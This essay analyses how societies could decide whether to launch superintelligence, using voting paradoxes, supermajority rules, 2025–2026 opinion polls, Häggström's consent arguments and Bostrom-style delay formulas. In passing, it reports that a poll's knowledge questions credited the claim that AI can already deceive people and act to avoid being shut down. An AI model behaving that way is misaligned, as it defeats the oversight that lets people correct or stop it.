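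On average, the share rose by 10 percentage points. It rose from 52% to 80% on whether towns near New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. Agreement about the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues, so the participants didn't simply come to hold the same opinion. The share rose by 15 points among people who ended the weekend better informed and by 5 points among the rest.

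These findings may not extend to AI. On the three issues that had already received the most public attention, the share fell by an average of 0.6 points. It rose by 8 points among the better-informed participants but fell by 11 among the others. AI risk also receives a lot of attention now, so a weekend of discussion might help only the people who learned a lot from it, though three issues are too few to show much. Rafiee Rad and Roy, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, use computer simulations to argue that the general case for deliberation needs qualifying too.

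People also have to agree on what the line measures. Someone who thinks the main question is how much risk to take will see a late pause as a compromise. The opponents in the earlier example are thinking about rival countries, so they see a late pause as the worst option. Discussion would prevent the cycle only if one side persuaded the other to look at the decision differently.

### Voting on the reasons

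A legislature or regulator often has to explain its decisions, so it may need to vote on reasons as well as policies. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol agree to launch superintelligence if and only if the gains justify a small risk and the risk is in fact small.

| | The gains justify a small risk | The risk is small | Go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
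| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for launching and rejects the launch. Legal scholars first noticed this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in courts. Most judges may find that a contract was valid and most that the defendant's conduct breached it, while most still find the defendant not liable.

Voting on numbers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ann has a risk threshold of 10% and estimates the risk at 5%. Bob's threshold is 20% and his estimate is 30%, while Carol's threshold is 2% and her estimate is 3%. Only Ann wants to launch. But the median threshold is 10% and the median estimate is 5%, so a group that used the medians would launch.

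List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem isn't limited to majority rule. They considered procedures that meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure accepts any combination of views, provided each person's own views are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which views.
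- **Systematicity:** the procedure treats every proposition in the same way, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same result.

No procedure that meets all three can guarantee that the group's views will also be complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

The example shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters. Three propositions have two supporters each: the gains justify a small risk, the risk is small, and the launch should not go ahead. If two votes are enough to accept a proposition, the group accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two votes aren't enough, the group can't reject the launch. Because its views must be complete, it has to accept the launch, which only Ann supports. It must then also accept both reasons for the launch, but each has only two votes, which aren't enough.

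Mongin (2018) writes in *Judgment Aggregation* that Arrow's framework deals with preferences and can't explain a conflict between reasons and conclusions. He adds that other researchers soon superseded List and Pettit's theorem with further impossibility results.

### Which vote should count

A group can avoid the dilemma by giving up systematicity and treating some propositions as more basic than others. In premise-based voting, Ann, Bob and Carol vote on the two reasons and accept whatever follows, so they launch. In conclusion-based voting, they vote only on whether to launch, and they decide against it. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) quote the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager admitting that they had no clear understanding of what a court should do in such a case.

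Premise-based voting gives the group public reasons, which it can apply to the next AI system too. The group could also leave the estimate of the risk to experts and vote only on how much risk to accept. However, premise-based voting can commit the group to something that nobody in it wants. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each condition gets two of the three votes, so premise-based voting would require the purchase. But each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose it.

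Whoever words the premises can also affect the result. Suppose an AI system can be launched if three officials decide that its risk is small. One worries about loss of control, another about misuse, and the third about neither. If they vote on whether the overall risk is small, the answer is no by 2 votes to 1. If they vote separately on loss of control and misuse, they find each risk small by 2 votes to 1, and the launch can go ahead.

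List and Pettit also point out that people may disagree about which propositions are the premises. Someone who is more confident that a launch would be wrong than in any estimate of the risk could take that judgment as a premise and conclude that the risk can't be small.

The group could instead give up anonymity and let one person or a small board resolve contradictions, as company directors often do. That would produce consistent decisions about AI, but only by giving a few people extra authority over a risk that everyone bears.

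For an irreversible launch, conclusion-based voting at least ensures that the group never launches against the wishes of most members. A stricter rule would require majorities for both the reasons and the launch. But that would make launching harder than holding back, so the group would need to justify treating the two choices differently.

### Supermajorities and the status quo

A supermajority rule can also prevent contradictions. List and Pettit report that a group voting on three linked propositions will have consistent views if it accepts only those with more than two-thirds of the vote. In the example, Ann, Bob and Carol would then reach no conclusion about the gains, the risk or the launch. The same requirement would stop the cycle over racing, pausing and banning, because each option beats another with exactly two-thirds of the vote. The policy already in force would remain.

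List and Pettit warn that a group which acts only when nearly everyone agrees would usually be in "a state of suspended animation". But AI companies can continue their work while a legislature is deadlocked, so a failure to agree doesn't necessarily keep anyone safe.

For the five voters with thresholds from 0% to 50%, the effect of requiring a larger majority depends on the status quo. It makes the group more cautious if launching needs approval, but makes the group accept more risk if development continues unless people vote to stop it.

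| Votes needed for a change | Launching is the change: allowed if risk is below | Stopping is the change: development continues unless risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | Never allowed | 50% |

Under a simple majority, the result doesn't depend on which option is the status quo. If a change needs four of the five votes, the highest acceptable risk is a hundred times greater when going ahead is the status quo than when stopping is. At a risk of 5%, for example, two vote to go ahead and three vote to stop. Neither side has four votes, so the status quo stays.

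There is a case for treating either holding back or continuing development as the status quo. No superintelligence exists yet, so launching one would change the world far more than holding back would. But development is already under way, and companies can generally do what the law doesn't forbid. In the United States, a law to stop them would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress if the president vetoed it, and a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. So under the present rules, the people who want to stop development may be the ones who need a supermajority.

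A legislature could let development continue but require a separate supermajority vote for launch. This works only if there is a recognisable launch to vote on. If companies release increasingly capable systems gradually, each one might seem like a small extension of what people already allow, and the vote might never happen.

The society could also decide which option counts as the status quo based on which mistakes it could correct. Voters can lift a pause that proves too cautious, but nobody can reverse extinction, which is a reason to require a larger majority to launch than to stop. A supporter of Bostrom's planner would reply that deaths during a pause are irreversible too.

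Voting on the rule first would not resolve the five voters' disagreement either. At a risk of 5%, the three who oppose the launch would want launching to require a supermajority, while the two who support it would want stopping the launch to require one. If a simple majority chose the rule, the three opponents would get their way, just as they would in a direct vote on the launch.

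## Public opinion and consent to the risk

No government has held a vote on launching superintelligence. Opinion polls are the closest substitute, and most of the recent ones cover only the United States. Most Americans want AI development to slow down. It is much less clear how large a risk of extinction they would accept, or whether a poll could ever count as consent to it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

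In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Because the signatories all chose to sign, their number is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

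The institute also paid for a poll, in which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They then rated lists of its possible benefits and risks, and said how companies should develop it, if at all.

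Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% wanted nobody to ever develop superintelligence, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Bryson Gillette classed 16% as ambiguous and another 16% as "bought in" to development under current conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

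When the institute launched the statement, its president, Max Tegmark, used that last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But his 95% includes people with no clear view and roughly 11% who would let companies develop it as part of their normal business. The 64% who object to developing it under current conditions are a better measure of opposition, though they include some who would never accept superintelligence and others who are waiting for proof that it is safe.

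Public buy-in, one of the statement's two conditions, might depend largely on the other, scientific consensus. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 34% who are waiting for confirmation would presumably join the 16% who already accept development. Support would then reach 50%, or 66% if everyone in the ambiguous group joined them too. The statement doesn't specify how large a majority it requires or which countries' citizens count.

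That consensus seems far off. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of them may believe that superintelligence will eventually be safe, but few would want a slowdown if they thought the safety problem was already solved.

Some of the poll's answers are hard to take at face value. For instance, 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23% called it a bad reason. Some of the 23% may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter. Others probably misread the question, which asked whether something bad was a good reason not to act.

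Bryson Gillette also found that people who scored higher on AI knowledge worried more. Of those with high scores, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who believed that AI was dangerous would find those questions easier, so the score partly measures existing worry about AI.

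### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the reaction as an online panic. Four national polls followed that month.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results of a poll that the research firm Public First ran for the news site Politico. YouGov ran a poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a poll by Bryson Gillette.

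| Poll | Dates | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pausing or continuing advanced AI | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Slowing or stopping AI | Slow down; very few want to stop completely |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | The pace of AI in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, about a quarter about right |
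| Bryson Gillette | End of September | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

The AP-NORC poll has the most reliable sample, because NORC recruits its panel at random instead of relying on people who sign up. But its question was about AI in general. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a truck driver says his main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He might well think AI is moving too fast even if he were certain it would never kill anyone.

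Bryson Gillette asked voters about superintelligence built by companies, so some of the 58% might accept a government or international project. However, 61% of the voters thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, and a different owner might not reassure them.

Poll results also depend on the options offered. Nearly half of Politico's respondents chose a pause when the main alternative was to continue. CBS News found little support for stopping AI completely and much more for slowing down. These results are compatible because a pause can be temporary, but a politician could cite the first as support for a halt or the second as evidence that hardly anyone wants one. CBS News also found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can slow down and stay ahead only if China also slows down or the American lead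 is large enough to outlast the slowdown.

The panic may have influenced these answers, but it can't explain all of the opposition, because the Future of Life Institute's poll had found plenty of it a year earlier.

Public First questioned 12,407 people in six countries. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian article based on a news agency's summary, reports that about 51% of respondents in Britain, 50% in Canada, 48% in France and the United States, and 45% in Germany saw risks from uncontrolled AI. The American figure matches the share who supported a pause, so the other figures probably measure support for a pause too. For Spain, the article gives only the 40% who wanted development to continue. The six countries contain about 8% of the world's population, and none of them is in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

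### How much risk people would accept

A person's estimate of the risk and their preferred policy don't reveal their risk threshold. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction and wants AI to slow down might want the same at 1%. In the survey for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents used one slider to rate how likely AI was to cause extinction within a decade or two, and another to rate the impact of extinction, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They also chose between speeding up AI, keeping the current pace, slowing down and pausing indefinitely. Their answers don't show how likely extinction would have to be for them to choose a different policy.

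Estimates of the risk also depend on who answers. Organisers of a public event on AI at Harvard University asked their audience a version of the question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. People who go to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the organisers also changed the wording slightly.

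Politico's poll comes closer to measuring what people would accept. According to *Politico*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups total 63%, but only 48% of respondents supported a pause, so at least 15% saw a moderate risk or worse and did not choose a pause. Some of them were undecided, and "moderate" could mean anything from 1% to 50%, so their answers don't show what level of risk people would tolerate.

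Another question made the trade-off explicit. *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that 43% of Americans would accept falling behind other countries for safer AI, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead. Even if these figures are accurate, the question doesn't specify how much risk people would be accepting.

On a personal website, Kruger describes a global vote on whether to build superintelligence. Building it would have a 90% chance of producing a utopia, in which nobody has to die of disease and everyone is richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance of killing everybody. Visitors to a website aren't a representative sample, but a polling company could put the same choice to people who are. It could tell some people that the chance of extinction is 10%, others 1% and others 0.1%. The probability at which support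 fell to half would be roughly the highest risk the median respondent would accept, which would determine the result of a majority vote.

Even this would measure only the highest risk respondents would accept to build superintelligence now instead of never. Bostrom's planner accepted far less risk when it could wait for a safer launch. Respondents might too, so the pollster would also need to offer the option of waiting.

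### The taxi and the bridge

Even if the public would accept a high risk from advanced AI, it would remain an open question whether a company may impose that risk without asking. Häggström (2025) wrote *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* before he criticised Bostrom for ignoring consent. The paper opens with a scenario in which you are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. This would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so most people would say no.

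Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release its GPT-5 model. He thinks three differences give Altman a stronger duty to hold back than the driver has. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The AI model could do much more good than saving five minutes, but it puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four. The driver also asked for permission, which Altman did not.

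The size of the benefits could justify the risk. If a passenger were bleeding to death and arriving five minutes sooner would save her, it might be reasonable for the driver to jump the gap. In his surgery comparison, Bostrom describes humanity as being in roughly that position. But the driver should still ask the other passengers first, unless there is no time.

OpenAI released GPT-5 later that month, and no such catastrophe followed. That doesn't show that the risk was acceptable, since the taxi would clear the gap 99 times out of 100. Häggström gives an earlier example from 1945, when Manhattan Project scientists tested the first atomic bomb. Some of them had investigated whether it might ignite the atmosphere and considered this very unlikely, but they ended their report (written up in 1946) by calling further work on the question "highly desirable". The people who went ahead with the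 test did not yet know, as physicists do now, that this could not have happened.

### A 2% threshold

According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI at which a person would still want development to continue. Aaronson's own is 2%. He argues that many other things threaten humanity, and that AI might save us from some of them.

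A 2% chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million deaths on average. Häggström makes the same calculation for a risk of one in a million, which gives 8,000 deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't consider this argument decisive, because calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. He accepts that some risks are too small to matter. He declines to name his own threshold but thinks the current risk is far above it, and well into double-digit percentages.

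Aaronson's 2% applies to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model, because the risks would accumulate. If every release has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of n releases does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the total risk would be 18% after ten releases and 51% after 35. With several companies each releasing several models a year, 35 releases wouldn't take long. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

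The risks may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the standard way of training AI produces systems that turn against people, and that the first release would reveal this. If the first release went well, the next 34 would add no risk, and the total would stay at 2%. But the danger may appear only once models are powerful enough, so safe early releases would be weak evidence that later ones are safe. A company that accepts a 2% risk each time would need to explain why the total risk doesn't grow with each release.

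### Why informed consent is so hard to apply

A doctor needs a patient's informed consent before operating. Häggström considers extending this rule to AI and runs into a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described in 2006. If everyone affected by a project can veto it, almost no large project can go ahead. If individuals can't veto it, some of them will face the risk without having agreed to it, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent.

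A patient can have a veto over an operation because other people don't need it. Anyone who vetoed superintelligence would also be refusing it for someone with a fatal disease who wants to take the chance. If the sick person could also veto any delay, no option would be permissible.

The two vetoes may not deserve equal weight. Many people believe we have a right not to be put in danger by others, but no right to a cure that others must risk their lives to produce. On this view, launching without consent wrongs everyone who objects, while refusing to launch wrongs nobody. The right not to be put in danger can't be absolute, because driving to work also exposes strangers to a small risk without their consent. It has to allow risks below some level, and people disagree about where that level is.

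Häggström concludes that informed consent in the medical sense doesn't suit decisions of this size, but that AI companies still need the collective consent of the population. He points out that even a successful transition to advanced AI would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, so people should have a say even if nobody dies. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

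His essay *Full speed ahead!* sets a more definite standard: a company should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before it builds superintelligence, though requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be "a bit much". This avoids the first half of Hansson's dilemma but accepts the second, because if 60% agreed, more than three billion people would face a risk they hadn't accepted. Häggström's standard therefore also assumes that a majority may expose a minority to a risk of death. Democracies already assume this when they go to war or build nuclear power stations, but in those cases the minority usually has some chance of surviving if the majority is wrong.

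### Whose values the experts use

Experts often advise governments on which risks to take, and their values can be unusual. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that researchers who study human extinction speak for humanity while relying on the values of a small, powerful minority. Cremer and Kemp call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it mainly to Bostrom's early work. The approach combines total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of wellbeing, with transhumanism, which values using technology to go beyond human limits. It also includes strong longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything that happens now.

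These values affect what counts as a disaster. One of Bostrom's definitions of an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would then count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. A person who accepts this definition has a strong reason to oppose a permanent ban on superintelligence, while someone who would be content with those billion years does not.

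The philosopher Toby Ord writes that if we steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think. Cremer and Kemp ask "who is 'we'?" Transhumanists see slower technological progress as a risk, while others see the danger in going faster. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord considers AI the greatest threat to humanity's future this century but recommends research on making it safe, instead of delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control.

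Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these values are rare is suggestive but limited. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of the 760 members of a transhumanist association who answered a 2007 survey, 90% were men, and the median age was between 30 and 33. Neither survey asked the general public what it wants from the future, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on this.

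The American polls suggest that at least one transhumanist hope is widely shared. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 58% of respondents called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% called it a bad one. The question didn't mention a downside, so the result doesn't show that people would risk extinction for this. Bostrom's later planner also leaves out future generations, so complaints about longtermism apply less to it. Critics can still object that a single author decided what everyone's life is worth.

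Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can be correct. People who wanted to abolish slavery were once a minority. But being right about morality doesn't give someone authority over everybody else, and they argue that nobody is certain enough about morality to justify letting a tiny group decide which risks humanity takes. They want wider participation, including both surveys and deliberation. One option is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and discuss it before voting. This could overcome some of the ignorance that affects polls, but the members would still be deciding for billions of people who never chose them.

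### The case for going ahead without a vote

A defender of the companies could question how much weight public opinion deserves. Only 24% of the respondents in Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll had high knowledge scores, and even people who work on AI gave conflicting answers. In that group, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was the most popular option, so at least a few must have supported both. Voters may also care less than their answers suggest. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about.

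Unstable opinions are an equally poor basis for a ban and for claiming that the public consents to the risk. In medicine, a patient who doesn't understand an operation hasn't agreed to it, and the doctor must usually explain it better before going ahead.

Waiting for consent also harms people who are sick. Suppose a worldwide consultation took two years and superintelligence could have prevented every death in that time. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people would die during the delay. Counting only people now alive, an extra 1.6% chance of extinction would cause as many expected deaths. The consultation would therefore save lives on balance only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than this, which it would not do if it merely confirmed what most people already thought. This gives the sick a strong claim to a quick decision, though not necessarily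 to a quick launch.

Another argument is that nobody held a worldwide vote on electricity, cars or the internet. Häggström agrees that giving everyone a veto would have stopped the technological progress that made the world rich. But governments could respond to deaths from cars with speed limits and seat belts, whereas extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Medicines may be a better precedent. The public elects governments that set up regulators, and manufacturers must test drugs before selling them. About three-quarters of Americans in the 2025 poll wanted similar rules for advanced AI. People could authorise such a procedure without voting on every model, but the comparison is imperfect because a patient can still refuse an approved drug.

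The most direct reply to Häggström is that elected governments already have the authority he is looking for. Voters choose representatives to make difficult decisions for them, including those about war and nuclear weapons, and a government doesn't lose that authority when a policy is unpopular. President Trump still holds office, for example, though only 31% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll approved of his handling of AI.

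This argument works better when a government has made the decision. Mousicos notes that the Trump administration has largely stayed away from regulating AI. A legislature that debated the risk of extinction and voted to accept it would have given the companies much clearer authority than one that never considered the question. Voters also lack an obvious way to change course at the next election. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% thought neither party would do a good job.

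Americans would delegate the decision about whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to make it, and technology companies came fourth. Scientists are well placed to estimate the risk, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear.

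### Who gets a vote

An elected government can speak only for its own citizens, and the United States has about 4% of the world's population. A failed AI launch in California would kill people in Kenya and Indonesia who had no part in electing the American government. When Politico asked about accepting risk to keep the United States ahead, the 37% who said yes were accepting it for everyone on Earth, in return for a lead that would mainly benefit Americans.

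Political philosophers have proposed that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, this would give foreigners a vote on American interest rates. A narrower rule would include them only when a decision could kill them, and a decision to build superintelligence clearly meets that test. That rule leads naturally to Häggström's majority of the world's population. But no institution exists to hold such a vote, and many governments don't allow free votes in their own countries. If billions of people can't safely express an opinion, a worldwide majority may be impossible to establish even if it exists.

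Children make majority consent harder to reach. About 30% of people are under 18, so if more than half of everyone alive must consent and only adults can do so, about 71% of adults have to agree. Counting only adults lowers the requirement to more than half of them, but it leaves out the people who have the most years to lose. Parents could vote on their children's behalf, as they already do when consenting to medical treatment. Many parents would probably be more cautious for a child than for themselves, although the parents of a child with an incurable disease might want to hurry.

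Among adults, people under 30 are more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times. That fits Bostrom's calculation that people with longer to live should prefer to wait, though younger people may simply be more worried about finding work. An electorate made up mostly of older people could decide differently from one that matched the whole population.

Future people can't vote, and it is hard to say how anyone could vote for them. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate that there might be 10¹⁶ of them if humanity remained on Earth. With one vote each, they would outnumber the living by more than a million to one, and the people who face death at launch would have almost no influence. Anyone voting for future people would also struggle to know what they wanted, because of the non-identity problem. An early launch, a late launch and a ban would each lead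 to a different population, and each population could be glad of the choice that produced it.

Living voters can still take later generations into account, as many people do when they think about their grandchildren. Their votes would then reflect how much they care about the future. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people consider possible lives as important as existing ones, but someone who gives possible lives only a little weight may still not want to risk ending humanity for a cure that could arrive later.

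## Humanity as one long-lived organism

Every model so far combines separate people into a group. Another approach treats the species as a single organism that could long outlive everyone now alive.

One argument that circulated online in 2026 uses this picture to explain the race to build superintelligence. A civilisation has no fixed lifespan, so it can wait until a launch is safe, but ageing will kill almost everyone now alive unless medicine advances very quickly. People alive when superintelligence becomes possible therefore have a reason to hurry, even if hurrying is bad for humanity as a whole. On this view, living people are misaligned with their own species, in the AI safety sense, and being mortal is enough to make them take too much risk even if they aren't reckless.

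### The species in the delay formula

We can test this with Bostrom's delay formula. It takes one hazard rate before launch and another after it. These rates can be the death rates of individual people or the chance per year that humanity dies out.

Suppose the background hazard, the chance that something other than the launch ends humanity, is 1 in 10,000 a year. A successful launch lowers it to 1 in 100,000, perhaps because superintelligence helps to prevent wars and pandemics. Humanity can then expect to last another 10,000 years without superintelligence and 100,000 with it. As in the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 20% and research removes 10% of what remains each year. The best delay is

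t* = (1/0.105) · ln[0.2 × (0.0001 + 0.105)/(0.0001 − 0.00001)] ≈ 52 years

By then the launch risk is under 0.1%. For a person with 40 years left, the same initial launch risk and rate of research gave a delay of eight months and a launch risk of 18.6%.

The difference comes from the risk of dying during the wait. In the first year, research lowers launch risk by about 2 percentage points. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, while humanity has a 0.01% chance of dying out.

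The species should indeed wait longer than its members, but only because it loses so little by waiting. The formula doesn't make humanity cautious in every case. If the only alternative to launching now is never to launch, a planner who cares only about the survival of the species accepts any risk below 1 − 10,000/100,000, or 90%. That is almost as high as the 97% for individuals.

The conflict between people and their species is also milder than the gap between eight months and 52 years suggests.

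| Launch after | Risk at launch | Average person can expect | Humanity can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 18.6% | 1,120 years | 81,400 years |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 1,020 years | 92,900 years |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 840 years | 97,400 years |
| 52 years | 0.09% | 410 years | 99,500 years |

A ten-year delay reduces the average person's life expectancy by about 100 years and gives humanity nearly two-thirds of what it could gain by waiting. Waiting another 42 years reduces that life expectancy by a further 610 years and adds much less for humanity. Such a compromise is harder for old people, because someone with only ten years left could expect 1,120 years of life from an immediate launch but 485 from a launch ten years later.

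### Binder's rule

Bostrom cites an earlier model of this choice, published by Binder in 2021. Binder assumes that a successful launch ends all danger of extinction, so only the chance of achieving one matters. That chance is the probability that humanity survives until the launch multiplied by the probability that the launch succeeds. Waiting lowers the probability of surviving until the launch but, if research makes progress, raises the probability that it succeeds.

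If s is the chance of a successful launch, s′ is its increase per year and λ is the background hazard, the best time to launch is when

s′/s = λ

Suppose the chance of success is 80% and another year of research would raise it to 82%. That is a proportional gain of 2.5%, so the planner waits if the background hazard is below 2.5% a year. If the launch risk falls at a continuous rate r and the background hazard is λ, the planner launches once the risk has fallen to λ/(λ + r).

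This is Bostrom's threshold with the hazard after launch set to zero. Assuming perfect safety after launch makes little difference in the example above, shortening the best delay from 52 years to 51.

The rule applies to anything that might be destroyed while it waits. If the background hazard is 1 in 1,000 a year and research removes 10% of the launch risk each year, a planner for humanity launches when the launch risk falls to 0.9%. A government that saw a 1% annual chance of being destroyed in a war would launch when the risk fell to about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the launch risk from 12% to 5% might then make humanity less safe, because the government would stop waiting.

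### What would make the species hurry

The example depends heavily on the background hazard. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the natural part of that hazard from humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years. It concludes that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years at the first rate, and about a 10% chance at the second. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000.

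Our ancestors never faced nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so we can infer little about these risks from their survival. The table shows how the best delay changes with the total background hazard. The launch risk again starts at 20%, and a successful launch always cuts the background hazard to a tenth.

| Background hazard per year | Research removes 10% of launch risk a year | Research removes 1% a year |
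|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 94 years | 750 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 52 years | 310 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 years | 89 years |
| 1 in 100 | 9 years | No delay |

A planner who treats humanity as one long-lived organism usually waits longer when research is slow, as does a planner who counts every generation equally. But when the background hazard is also high, the first planner launches at once, because something else will probably destroy humanity before the research produces results. If research achieved nothing, this planner would launch at any risk below 90%.

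If research removed 10% of the launch risk each year, an immediate launch at a 20% risk would be justified only if the background hazard were above 3% a year. At that hazard, humanity would have a shorter life expectancy than the average person. If research removed only 1% of the launch risk each year, a background hazard of 0.29% a year, or a 25% chance of extinction per century, would be enough.

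In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, or 0.18% a year. That figure includes AI risk and disasters short of extinction, so the background extinction hazard is lower on his estimates. Even if it were 0.18%, launching AI immediately would make sense for the species only if research removed less than about 0.6% of the launch risk each year.

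*Differential technological development* describes a simple model that gives a stronger case for speed. The model is based on a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. In it, faster AI progress could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks, because the world would spend less time facing the other risks without AI's help. People who attend such a conference probably rate those risks higher than most experts would.

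The background hazard may also change during the wait, which the formula ignores. Bostrom cites a 2020 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster economic growth might shorten this period and make long-term survival more likely, even if it raised near-term risk. But if countries are about to become safer without superintelligence, there is less reason to launch it early.

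### Why the stakes aren't infinite

A stronger version of the online argument makes two claims that the calculation contradicts. The first is that, for a civilisation with no fixed lifespan, the danger of launching too early infinitely outweighs any benefit. The second is that, for mortal individuals, the benefits of speed infinitely outweigh the drawbacks.

The claim about civilisation wrongly assumes that waiting does no harm, which makes any benefit infinitely larger by comparison. With a background hazard of 1 in 10,000, the benefit of waiting is about 300 times the harm in the first year. After 40 years it is about 3.5 times the harm, and after 52 years the two are equal. If humanity faced no danger besides superintelligence, a planner who cared only about humanity's survival would never launch it, because there would be nothing for it to protect humanity from.

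A long future doesn't automatically have overwhelming value. *Summary high risk low reward* points out that continuing risk reduces the value of every later century. At a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. Preventing one catastrophe becomes overwhelmingly valuable if humanity can then bring the remaining risks close to zero and keep them there.

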